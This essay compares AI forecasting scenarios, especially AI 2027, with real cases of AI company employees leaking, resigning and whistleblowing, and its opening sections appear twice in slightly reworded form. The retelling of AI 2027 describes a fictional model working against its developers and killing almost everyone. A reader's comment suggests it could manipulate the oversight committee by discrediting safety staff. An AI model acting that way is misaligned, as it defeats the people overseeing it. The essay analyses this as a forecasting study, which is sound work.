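# Employees, safety teams and whistleblowers in AI scenarios, compared with the real record

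## Scenario forecasts and what company insiders can do

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence are written as stories. They follow an AI company month by month as its models grow more capable, and describe who learns what, who objects and who decides. Employees have important parts in several of these stories, as they have had in real disputes at AI companies since 2018, so the fiction can be compared with the record.

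In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, safety researchers at an AI company find evidence that a new, still-secret model is working against the people who built it. They write an internal memo, someone leaks it to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether the company may keep using the model. Real employees have taken broadly similar steps, though seldom in such a neat order. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a January 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, lists staff who resisted military contracts, staff who asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own company, and others who quit when they found they could not change their company's direction. The main points to compare between the scenario and the real cases are how far employees' concerns got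 and what stopped them.

### A forecast in the form of a story

Most professional AI forecasters produce numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concentrates on expert surveys, prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes), models that start from the supply of computing power, and trend extrapolation. It treats scenarios, and even science fiction, as complements to these methods. It suggests that narrative may work better for thinking about a break in the trend, and that it can give decision-makers a feel for possibilities that quantitative models capture badly.

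A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event by some date, but it need not describe how the event would come about. A narrative scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI development might go, meant to be plausible and checkable. Herman Kahn developed the method at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War. He thought of scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and to the points where somebody has to make a decision.

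The AI Futures Project team, which includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote its scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. It then wrote a second, more hopeful ending that splits from the first at a branch point, an event after which a scenario can lead to different futures. The team says it aimed for predictive accuracy but depicted only one of many possible futures. It also says that 2027 was its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), though its members' median estimates were somewhat later.

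A scenario has to commit to one outcome for each event, even when the outcome is uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) points out how awkward it would be to write that the United States nationalises the technology "with 38% probability" and then carry on with the plot. But each uncertain event makes the whole plot less likely. If a plot contains ten events, and each has an 80 per cent chance given everything before it, the whole plot has a chance of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Readers tend to overestimate that chance because an event that is easy to picture seems more likely, a bias that psychologists call the simulation heuristic. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* concludes that anyone who wants a scenario to predict accurately should follow the rules of probability rather than write it like fiction.

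Writing a scenario forces the writer to think carefully about how people would act. The AI Futures Project essay recommends asking "what happens next?" at every step, and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. The essay gives an example. The writers wanted the US and China to agree on a pause in AI development, but noticed that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not exist, so they had to go back and add a crash programme to build it earlier in the story.

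Our researcher has a well-paid job, probably a financial stake in the company, and colleagues she likes. Under that test, if she simply follows her material incentives, she keeps quiet, and so does everyone else. The essay does allow actors to depart from their interests, for instance through ignorance or failures of coordination, so long as the author makes the reason explicit. A reader objects in a comment beneath it that the test still fails for political leaders who act on ego or whim. Employees who speak up at their own expense pose a similar problem for forecasters, because they act on conscience. Such people exist, but it is hard to predict how many a given company will have.

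Scenario writers can avoid this difficulty altogether by combining conditions instead of telling a dated story. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* starts from nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold (even if nobody uses that ability) and whether a binding international safety agreement exists. The team cut down the 512 possible combinations and grouped them into roughly ten types of future, which it calls "not predictive". None of the conditions it lists concerns what employees do. Its longer list does include a public backlash, defined as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress. Someone writing a dated story would have to explain what set off the backlash, but this method allows the team to assume it.

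### Why the plot needs an insider

An insider is a current or recent employee or contractor of an AI company who knows things the public does not. The word does not imply wrongdoing, unlike "insider threat", which security engineers use for staff who steal or sell secrets. In scenarios, the most important insiders usually work on a safety team, whose job is to find and reduce the dangers of the company's own models. The company is usually a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models of its time.

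Insiders give scenario writers a way for the public to learn about a secret model and react to it. The most dangerous model in a scenario is typically one the company has not released, so the public, the press and most of the government don't know it exists. In *AI 2027*, full knowledge of one such model is limited to a "silo" of the immediate team, company leaders, security staff, a few dozen US officials and many Chinese spies. An outside evaluator's test or an accident that nobody can hide could also reveal the model, but an employee with a document is the simplest way, and the writer can time the leak to suit the plot.

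Insiders also give the company an internal opposition. Without one, the author has to write "the company decides to continue", as if everyone there agreed. With a worried safety team, the scenario can show people who have seen the same evidence disagreeing about whether to stop, and the reader can follow why the decision might go either way.

Readers should be a little suspicious of insiders in scenarios, because a character's usefulness to the author is no evidence that such a person will appear. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn wanted scenarios to be plausible, meaning that the people in them behave as analysts and policymakers are likely to believe such people behave. But he also warned against sticking to the plausible, because history is full of sequences that most observers would have found incredible beforehand. So a whistleblower scene may feel right only because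 it matches what readers expect from films and newspapers, and a scene that feels absurd might still happen. To make progress, we need to look at what real insiders have done.

### Leaks, warnings and resignations

A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone who might act on it, inside or outside the company. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of internal information, whether or not it reveals danger or wrongdoing. The fictional memo in *AI 2027* involves both, which is one reason people confuse them, but many cases involve only one or neither.

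An engineer who tells a journalist the launch date of the company's next product has leaked information but hasn't warned anyone. A researcher who tells a regulator that managers concealed a failed safety test is a whistleblower, even if the public never hears about it, and calling her report a leak is misleading if the law entitles her to make it. An employee who resigns and posts a letter about his grave concerns, with no facts that outsiders didn't already have, has disclosed nothing confidential. The public learns that someone with access to the facts decided to leave, which is some evidence about the facts but fits several explanations. He might have seen something frightening, lost an argument about strategy, or wanted a different job and felt strongly about the state of the world. Journalists can describe all three people as "insiders sounding the alarm", but only the researcher has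 given anyone something specific to investigate.

### Exit and voice

An insider with a concern can object internally, report to an authority, go to the press, resign, or act together with colleagues. The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* offers a useful way to sort these options. It deals with how people respond when an organisation they belong to, or a firm they buy from, gets worse. Exit means leaving, voice means trying to change the organisation by complaining, arguing or protesting, and loyalty is the attachment that makes people reluctant to leave.

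Objecting internally is the quietest form of voice. Reporting to an authority and going to the press are also voice, but they bring in an outsider who can put pressure on the company. Resigning is exit. Acting with colleagues can be voice alone, as in a petition, or voice backed by possible exit, as in a joint threat to quit. Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* notes that a threat of exit can make an organisation more or less attentive to complaints, depending on who is leaving, when, and how the departure affects the interests of the people in charge.

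In a later essay on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that he had originally assumed exit was generally costless, except where loyalty intervenes, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. He then discussed situations in which people had underrated voice. His original assumption fits a customer who switches brands much better than it fits an AI researcher who resigns. The researcher may lose money, and she certainly loses her view of the next model. She can speak more freely after leaving, but within a few months her knowledge is out of date, and her former managers can truthfully say so.

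The scheme has gaps. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Hirschman treats loyalty mainly as a brake on exit and voice, and the three together do not cover everything people do when an organisation declines. An anonymous leaker is hard to classify, since she uses voice towards the outside world while her manager sees only a loyal employee. So is someone who leaves to found a rival. As Brookings recounts, people who quit OpenAI went on to start Anthropic, and their departure put competitive pressure on OpenAI, which is a good deal more than Hirschman's customer does by changing brands.

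### Five steps from a worry to a decision

Exit and voice are the insider's actions, but whether they change anything also depends on other people. It helps to break the route from action to effect into five steps.

1. *An insider knows of a danger.* This is less automatic than it sounds. In the fictional company of *AI 2027*, an engineer outside the silo could be as brave as you like and would have nothing to report.
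2. *The insider is willing to speak.* AI company staff have written open letters asking for more whistleblower protection, as Brookings mentions. That suggests some of them thought the price of speaking was too high.
3. *The insider reaches an audience.* The employees who took their complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission chose an audience with legal powers of investigation. A worried post on an internal message board may reach only people who already agree.
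4. *The audience believes the insider.* The fictional safety team in *AI 2027* has several odd test results and no decisive proof, and informed colleagues read the same results as inconclusive.
5. *Someone with power acts.* When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, staff threatened to leave en masse and he came back. The staff were not warning of a danger, but it is a clear instance of employees getting a decision reversed.

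A warning can fail at any of these steps, and what the public sees depends on which one. If it fails at the second, the public sees nothing and may conclude that nothing was wrong. If it fails at the fifth, there may be headlines, hearings and much concern, but the model keeps running. The cases that reach the newspapers are also a skewed sample, because they have all got through at least the first three steps.

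Different people can take different steps. The researcher who understands the test results may never talk to a reporter, while a colleague who only partly understands them does. This makes the second step easier, because only one person in the group has to be willing, and the fourth harder, because the person who talks may not be able to answer questions.

### Getting a hearing and getting a halt

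The fourth and fifth steps differ in the way agenda power differs from stopping power. Agenda power is the ability to make decision-makers take up a question, while stopping power is the ability to prevent a release or end a training run. The leaked memo in *AI 2027* helps to put the model's future before a committee, where the researchers argue their case, but the committee makes the decision.

A Brookings essay makes a strong case that employees have power over AI companies. It argues that very few people can extend what the best models do, and that losing them could be fatal to a company, so executives have to listen to them. It reports an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, a number it says has since grown, and puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. It also says that executives agree with this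 argument in private, which readers cannot check. But the essay concedes that there may be no single employee who can stop a release. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, the leaders control that money, and when someone resigns on principle, another person takes the job, often with similar ideas.

I think the concession matters more than the headline claim.

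## Scenario forecasts and what company insiders can do

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence are written as stories. They follow an AI company month by month as its models grow more capable, and describe who learns what, who objects and who decides. Company employees play important parts in several of these stories and have done so in real disputes at AI companies since 2018, so the fiction can be compared with the record.

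In both scenarios and real cases, the main question is how far a researcher's concern gets. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional account published in April 2025, a company's safety researchers find signs of misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, in a model that is still secret. They write an internal memo, someone leaks it to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether the company may keep using the model. Real employees have taken broadly similar steps. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a January 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, lists staff who resisted military contracts, staff who asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own company, and others who quit after finding that they could not change their company's direction.

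### A forecast in the form of a story

Most professional AI forecasters produce quantitative forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concentrates on expert surveys, prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes), models based on the supply of computing power, and trend extrapolation. It treats scenarios, and even science fiction, as complements to these methods. It suggests that narrative may work better for thinking about a break in the trend, and that it can give decision-makers a feel for possibilities that quantitative models capture badly.

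A probability forecast estimates how likely an event is by some date, but it may not explain how the event would happen. A narrative scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI development might go, meant to be plausible and checkable. Herman Kahn developed the scenario method at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War. He thought of scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and to the points where somebody has to make a decision.

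The AI Futures Project team, which includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote its scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. It then wrote a second, more hopeful ending that splits from the first at a branch point, the event after which a scenario divides into different futures. The team says it aimed for predictive accuracy but depicts only one of many possible futures. It also says that 2027 was its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), while its members' median estimates were somewhat later.

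A scenario has to choose one outcome at each step, even when several are plausible. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises the technology "with 38% probability" and then carry on with the plot. But each choice makes the whole plot less likely. If a plot contains ten events, and each has an 80 per cent chance given everything before it, the whole plot has a chance of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Readers tend to feel that added events make a plot more likely, because an event that is easy to picture seems more probable, a bias that psychologists call the simulation heuristic. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* concludes that anyone who wants a scenario to predict accurately should follow the rules of probability rather than write it like fiction.

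Writing a scenario makes its author think carefully about how people would act. The AI Futures Project essay recommends repeatedly asking "what happens next?" and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. In the essay's example, the team wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development, but noticed that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not exist. They had to go back and add a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story.

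That test gives a slightly uncomfortable result for the researcher with the secret. She has a well-paid job, probably a financial stake in the company, and colleagues she likes. If she follows her material incentives, she keeps quiet, and so does everyone else. The essay does allow actors to depart from their interests, for reasons such as ignorance or failures of coordination, so long as the author makes the reason explicit. A reader objects in the comments that the test still fails for political leaders who act on ego or whim. Employees who speak up against their own interests pose a similar problem for the forecaster, though they act on conscience. Such people exist, but it is hard to say in advance how many work at a given company.

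The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* starts from nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international safety agreement exists. The team cut down the 512 possible combinations and grouped them into roughly ten types of future, which it calls "not predictive". None of the conditions it lists concerns what employees do. Its longer list does include a public backlash, defined as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress. This method lets the team assume a backlash without explaining what set it off, as someone writing a dated story would have to do.

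### Why the plot needs an insider

An insider is a current or recent employee or contractor of an AI company who knows things the public does not. The word does not imply wrongdoing, unlike "insider threat", which security engineers use for staff who steal or sell secrets. The insiders who matter most in scenarios usually belong to a safety team, whose job is to find and reduce the dangers of the company's own models. The company is usually a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models of its time.

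Insiders give scenario writers a way to let the public find out about a secret model and react to it. The most dangerous model in the story is typically one that the company has not released, so the public, the press and most of the government don't know it exists. In the scenario *AI 2027*, full knowledge of one such model stays within a "silo" of the immediate team, company leaders, security staff and a few dozen US officials, plus many Chinese spies. An outside evaluator might test the model and reveal what it can do, or the model might cause an accident that nobody can hide. But an employee who leaks a document is the simplest option, and the writer can place the leak wherever the plot needs it.

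Insiders also give the company in a scenario an internal opposition. Without one, the author has to write "the company decides to continue", as if several thousand employees all agreed. If the scenario includes a worried safety team, people who have seen the same evidence can argue for stopping or for continuing, and the reader can see why the decision might go either way.

Readers should be a little suspicious of such characters, since being useful to the author doesn't make them any more likely to appear in reality. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn says he wants scenarios to be plausible, meaning that the people in them behave as analysts and policymakers are likely to believe such people behave. But he also warns against sticking to the plausible, because history is full of sequences that most observers would have found incredible beforehand. So a whistleblower scene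 may feel right only because it matches what readers expect from films and newspapers, and one that feels absurd might still happen. Judging these scenes requires looking at what real insiders have done.

### Leaks, warnings and resignations

A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone who might act on it, inside or outside the company. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of internal information, whether or not it reveals anything dangerous or wrong. The fictional memo in *AI 2027* involves both a whistleblower and a leak, but many cases involve only one.

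An engineer who tells a journalist the launch date of the company's next product has leaked information but has not warned anyone of anything. A researcher who tells a regulator that managers concealed a failed safety test is a whistleblower, even if the public never hears about it. If the law entitles her to make the report, calling it a leak is misleading. A third employee, who resigns and posts a letter about his grave concerns that contains no facts outsiders did not already have, has disclosed nothing confidential. His decision to leave is some evidence about the facts, because he had access to them, but it fits several explanations. He might have seen something frightening, lost an argument about strategy, or wanted a different job and felt strongly about the state of the world. Only the researcher has given anyone something specific to investigate, though a news story can present all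 three as "insiders sounding the alarm".

### Exit and voice

A worried insider can object internally, report to an authority, go to the press, resign, or act together with colleagues. The economist Albert Hirschman provided a useful way to sort these options in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, about how people respond when a firm or organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to change the organisation by complaining, arguing or protesting. Loyalty is the attachment that holds people back from leaving.

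Objecting internally is the quietest form of voice. Reporting to an authority and going to the press are also voice, but they bring in an outsider who can put pressure on the company. Resigning is exit. Acting with colleagues can be voice alone, as in a petition, or voice backed by a threat of exit, as when employees say they will quit together. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a threat of exit can make an organisation more or less attentive to complaints, depending on who is leaving, when, and how the departure affects the interests of the people in charge.

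In a later essay on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that he had originally assumed exit generally required no sacrifice except where loyalty intervened, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. He went on to discuss situations in which voice had been more important than people supposed. His original assumption fits a customer who switches brands much better than it fits an AI researcher who quits. The researcher may give up money, and she certainly loses her inside view of the next model. Within a few months her knowledge is out of date, and her former managers can truthfully say so.

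According to the encyclopedia entry, Hirschman treats loyalty mainly as a restraint on exit and voice, and the three together do not cover everything people do when an organisation declines. An anonymous leaker is hard to classify because she uses voice outside the company while appearing loyal to her manager. Employees who leave to found a rival are also hard to classify. As Brookings recounts, people who quit OpenAI went on to start Anthropic, and their departure put competitive pressure on OpenAI, well beyond what Hirschman's customer does by changing brands.

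### Five steps from a worry to a decision

Exit and voice describe what the insider does, but their effect also depends on other people. It helps to break the route from action to effect into five steps.

1. *An insider knows of a danger.* This is less automatic than it sounds. In the fictional company of *AI 2027*, an engineer outside the silo could have all the courage in the world and nothing to report.
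2. *The insider is willing to speak.* AI company staff have written open letters asking for more whistleblower protection, as Brookings mentions. That suggests some of them thought the price of speaking was too high.
3. *The insider reaches an audience.* The employees who took their complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission chose an audience with legal powers of investigation. A worried post on an internal message board may reach only people who already agree.
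4. *The audience believes the insider.* The fictional safety team in *AI 2027* has several odd test results and no decisive proof, and informed colleagues call the same results inconclusive.
5. *Someone with power acts.* When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, staff threatened to leave en masse and he came back. The staff were not reporting a danger, but it is a clear instance of employees getting a decision reversed.

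A warning can fail at any of these steps. If it fails at the second, the public never hears of it and may conclude that nothing was wrong. If it fails at the fifth, there may be headlines, hearings and widespread concern, but the model keeps running. The cases reported in newspapers are therefore a skewed sample, because they have all passed the steps where most unheard warnings stop.

Different people can take different steps. The researcher who understands the test results may never talk to a reporter, while a colleague who half understands them does. Someone is then more likely to speak up, since only one person in the group has to be willing, but that person is harder to believe because they may not be able to answer questions.

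### Getting a hearing and getting a halt

A fast-moving story can blur the difference between agenda power, the ability to make decision-makers take up a question, and stopping power, the ability to prevent a release or end a training run. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo helps put the model's future before a committee, and the researchers can argue their case there, but the committee decides.

A Brookings essay makes a strong case that employees have power, because very few people can extend what the best models do. Its author reports an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, a number he says has since grown, and he puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. He argues that losing such people could be fatal to a company, so executives have to listen to them. He says executives agree with him in private,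 which readers cannot check. But he concedes that no single employee may be able to stop a release. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, company leaders control that money, and when someone resigns on principle, another person takes the job, often with similar ideas.

Because researchers are scarce, a company will listen to a single one who raises a concern. A group of them has something close to a veto if enough would leave over the same issue, but only while the company cannot do without them. The formal powers that the essay proposes are modest by comparison. Employees would elect a board member, who would presumably have one vote among several, and a staff council would advise executives.

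## AI 2027: a leaked memo and a divided committee

In *AI 2027*, being heard does not guarantee that safety researchers get a halt. The scenario has two endings, and its insiders do the same things before both. The researchers get a hearing, and ten committee members then decide what happens to the model. They vote to carry on in one ending and to slow down in the other.

### The writers and their exercises

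Five people wrote the scenario, which AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before, and the team says experience at OpenAI helped inform the story. He had also written a rougher scenario in August 2021, which got many things wrong but foresaw $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on AI chip exports. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their material in a livelier style. The team credits him with the fun parts of the story and itself with the boring parts, but doesn't say whether the whistleblower was his contribution.

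The tabletop exercises are a likely origin for the story's insiders. In its summary of the method, AI Futures Project says that dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work gave feedback, but it doesn't say how many of them, or of the players, worked at AI companies. At least one former insider has played. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes a session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each round lasted half an hour and covered a few months of the forecast, and Adler played the AI rather than an employee. His session may well have taken place after the scenario came out, so it doesn't show that insiders shaped the plot.

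The team also lets other people run the exercise, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the listing for a later session in Montréal, says players take the roles of the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs, and a leading AI company. The company role covers both its leadership and its safety team. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and settles contested actions, using dice if necessary. A session takes three or four hours.

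In such a game, a player on the safety team can hand her memo to the player who speaks for the press without losing her shares or hiring a lawyer. The organisers ask everyone to act as the real actor would, given what it knows and wants. That presumably helps, but imagined financial risks deter people less than real ones. One or two players also stand in for a whole team, including its cautious members and its doubters, and those players have come hoping that something will happen. If the original exercises worked similarly, they would have tended to overstate how readily insiders speak out.

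AI 2027 covers the leak in one sentence. None of its more than one hundred numbered notes explains the leak, though some cover matters as small as the type of government contract the company signs. By contrast, Chinese spies' theft of an earlier model gets its own appendix. Readers never learn the whistleblower's name, job or motive, or what happens to the person afterwards. Nothing in the text connects the character to Kokotajlo's own departure from OpenAI.

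### From the purge to the front page

AI 2027 calls its fictional company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. In January 2027, OpenBrain restricts full knowledge of its best model to a silo of 250 people, which a footnote divides into 200 from the company and 50 from the government. Of the 200 company employees, 140 work on making models more capable and 10, or one in twenty, work on alignment, which means trying to get a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Another 40 handle security, monitoring and the company's formal risk assessments.

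The safety researchers start from a weak position. By April, most people at the company think that its methods seem to work well enough, that a team is looking into the concerns, and that anyone who disagrees has to prove their case. The researchers cannot do so, because they disagree about what goals their models have and have no way to check.

OpenBrain purges its staff in May. Its contract with the US Department of Defense requires everyone who works on its models to hold a security clearance within two months, and most employees get one quickly. The company sidelines or fires some non-Americans and some people with suspect political views. It also sidelines or fires people who sympathise with AI safety, because it fears they might blow the whistle, though AI 2027 doesn't suggest that any of them has leaked anything. Losing all these employees hurts the company only a little, because AI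 already does so much of the work. Rival American companies adopt some of the same measures. AI 2027 described this fictional purge eighteen months before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

By June most of the human staff cannot contribute anything useful. The best researchers still have some judgement the models lack about which experiments are worth running, and they work longer and longer hours to keep up. They know these are the last few months in which their labour matters. In a supplementary note, AI Futures Project estimates that research would slow by 50 per cent without humans.

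By that estimate, employees could halve the company's speed by walking out in June. This gives them real bargaining power, and they know they will soon lose it. If they were ever going to threaten to resign together, June would be the time, so it is odd that nobody does. Exhaustion may be part of the reason, and the people most likely to organise such a threat may have lost their jobs in May, but AI 2027 doesn't discuss the possibility of one.

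In August the White House, worried about China, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. By September the company has a new model, Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and the alignment researchers learn of several signs that it is misaligned. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that the model is working against the company. The researchers circulate an internal memo making the case for concern.

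In a series of tense meetings, the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 until the team can run more tests. It wants to bring back the previous model and use it to design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Agent-4 keeps running, even though the researchers have used their internal channels much as a company would want and their managers have listened.

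In October someone leaks the memo to the New York Times, which reports that a secret AI is out of control. The newspaper also publishes test results on Agent-4's ability to help make biological weapons, persuade people and do most white-collar jobs. These results broaden the story's audience a good deal, because readers who can't follow the argument about misalignment, or don't care about it, may still care about their jobs.

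The backlash is enormous, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to it. Congress subpoenas administration officials, company executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators say stopping AI is their top priority, for various reasons. Twenty per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI, and several other governments join them in demanding a pause.

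White House officials are already nervous because the speed of progress keeps surprising them, and they also worry that OpenBrain has become too powerful. They expand the company's defence contract to create an Oversight Committee of government representatives and company leaders. They consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but drop the idea after intense protests from employees.

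The protest is the employees' only successful mass action in the scenario, and they use it to save their boss, much as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. It doesn't obviously help the safety team. In their briefing, the alignment researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Less worried researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring, which lets the company continue at almost full speed.

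### Two votes of six to four

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and its leaders convince themselves too easily that they have dealt with the risk, but the fixes have not worked. The alignment researchers grow more suspicious, and the company ignores their urgent memos as it ignored earlier ones. By November OpenBrain has a far more capable successor to Agent-4, and anyone who doubts that model sounds like a conspiracy theorist. AI 2027 gives December 2027, two months after the vote, as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

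AI 2027 mentions no leak of the later memos, even though the October leak caused an uproar and the danger has grown since. The scenario partly explains why. Months have passed without a disaster, the government has announced that it is in charge, and the public remembers earlier AI scares that came to nothing. A few people still give warnings, but hardly anyone believes them. A leak about a danger that has not yet arrived may make people less likely to believe the next leak.

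In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way because of public pressure and its members' own fears. OpenBrain first restricts Agent-4 without shutting it down, then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers after quick vetting. This multiplies the company's expertise by about five and reduces groupthink. The enlarged team finds enough evidence to persuade the leaders to shut Agent-4 down. AI 2027 says in a footnote that most people would have found the evidence far more than enough. By January 2028, hundreds more alignment researchers have joined.

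In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down while the evidence is still circumstantial, and stronger evidence emerges because of the slowdown. In the race ending, the committee carries on, so the researchers never get the time or the colleagues to find out whether they were right. If a committee demands proof before it will slow down, it may be demanding evidence that only a slowdown can produce.

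Insiders have one more success in this ending. In March 2028, with a presidential election approaching, the committee must decide who may use its latest model as a campaign adviser. It gives both main parties the same access, partly because some members are idealistic and partly because of an "implicit threat of whistleblowing". Nobody has to leak anything, because the members expect that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if they learned that the committee was choosing the next president.

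This threat is easier to believe than the October leak because the accusation would be simple. An employee would need only a few records to show that the committee was helping one candidate, and wouldn't need a theory of how AI models work. In October, the alignment researchers have to persuade people that ambiguous test results are evidence of something sinister, while colleagues with the same training say they aren't.

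The safety team loses an argument even in the slowdown ending. In April 2028 OpenBrain's models again start to become too advanced for humans to understand. People disagree about whether the models can be trusted, and some of the staff beg for more time. The company refuses because DeepCent is close behind. Most people fare well because the earlier alignment work holds up, but nobody at the company could have been sure it would when the company decided to continue.

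A small group, the Oversight Committee, ends up in control. One of the writers told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that this happens because the committee's members control the AIs, and that it combines chief executives with government officials, especially the president. So a leak about one company's secret model leads, within a year or so, to an unelected committee with more power than any government has had.

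The same leak precedes both endings, so it cannot explain why they differ. It moves the decision from OpenBrain's leaders, who had already heard the researchers out and kept going, to a committee that includes outsiders. If two of the six members who vote to continue in the race ending switched sides, the committee would vote 6–4 to slow down. AI 2027 doesn't identify those two members. It attributes the vote to slow down to public anger and fear of misalignment, but both are also present in the race ending.

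The two endings are not necessarily equally likely, even though the votes have the same margin. The team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible. It then went back to the same starting point and wrote the slowdown ending, based on what would most likely leave humans in control. The vote in the race ending is therefore closer to a forecast. The writers needed the vote in the slowdown ending to reach a better outcome, so it is weaker evidence of how a real committee would behave.

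### How well the links hold

The scenario's most optimistic assumption may be that researchers catch Agent-4. AI Futures Project says it is "very plausible" that nobody would have caught it, and that it doesn't know how much effort or expertise a real company would devote to looking. If the researchers had found nothing, employees would have had no memo to leak.

The company's hesitation is quite believable, because the signs of misalignment might all be false alarms. The less worried researchers can also argue that even a misaligned model could do little harm while other systems monitor it inside secure data centres. A committee member has to weigh the chance that the model is misaligned, multiplied by the damage it might do, against the harm of losing the lead to China. Sensible, honest people can disagree when that chance is disputed and both harms would be enormous, and the scenario is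 stronger for not making the six obvious villains.

AI 2027 doesn't adequately explain how the leaker escaped OpenBrain's security measures. The company purged safety sympathisers to prevent leaks, and later wiretapped its staff. But a purge can only remove people whose sympathies are visible. An engineer who was happy with the company's methods in May could pass her clearance, read the memo in September and change her mind. The wiretaps do catch the last Chinese spy, but they are better suited to catching spies, who have to report repeatedly, than someone who leaks a single document. Because the memo had circulated, the leaker need not have been one of the ten alignment researchers.

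The silence of the people fired in May is harder to explain. They still count as insiders, and the company has just given them a grievance and stopped their pay. Yet none of them seems to talk to a reporter in the five months before the leak. They might fear prosecution, since it is hard to determine what a cleared employee may lawfully disclose, or they might know only about older models. AI 2027 doesn't discuss this. A real company that fired people it thought likely to leak would run some risk of prompting them to do so.

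The slowdown ending also moves quickly. OpenBrain spends October training a safer model, so the leak, the subpoenas, the foreign protests, the new committee, the employees' campaign for their chief executive and the vote must all fit into the early part of that month. The company also has to vet several dozen outside researchers, although in May even expedited clearances had a two-month deadline.

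The scenario sets up parts of this better than it first appears. The public already disliked OpenBrain before the newspaper story, with 25 per cent approving and 60 per cent disapproving in July. The committee does not need a new law, because the government gets its seats by amending a contract it already has with OpenBrain, which could happen fast if both sides wanted it. AI 2027 notes that Congress and the courts are too slow and too poorly informed to stop the company. Congress halts nothing in either ending, though in the slowdown ending it passes some payments for displaced workers. An angry public and a quick contract amendment are each plausible. Getting through the whole list in a couple of weeks is much less plausible, and a delay of even two months would matter in a story where the AI makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

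One reader also questioned why Agent-4, which has a great deal to lose from the vote, seems to do nothing while ten people decide its future. The reader suggested that it might reveal misconduct by safety-minded employees and committee members, or give better advice to the faction that wanted to continue. One of the writers replied that this was the best objection the team had received so far. He had considered it before publication but kept the story as it was because the model might be brilliant at research and much worse at corporate politics. He added that the race ending already depicts successful political meddling by the AI, so the objection mostly counts against the slowdown ending. He said no such meddling had happened in the team's exercises, but allowed that the players might have lacked imagination.

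If the objection is right, the insiders' position is worse than the scenario suggests. They would be arguing before a committee while the model they oppose, which has access to the company's internal affairs, damaged their reputations. The writer's reply also makes the 6–4 vote to slow down look more fragile, since the vote depends on a very capable model being bad at one thing.

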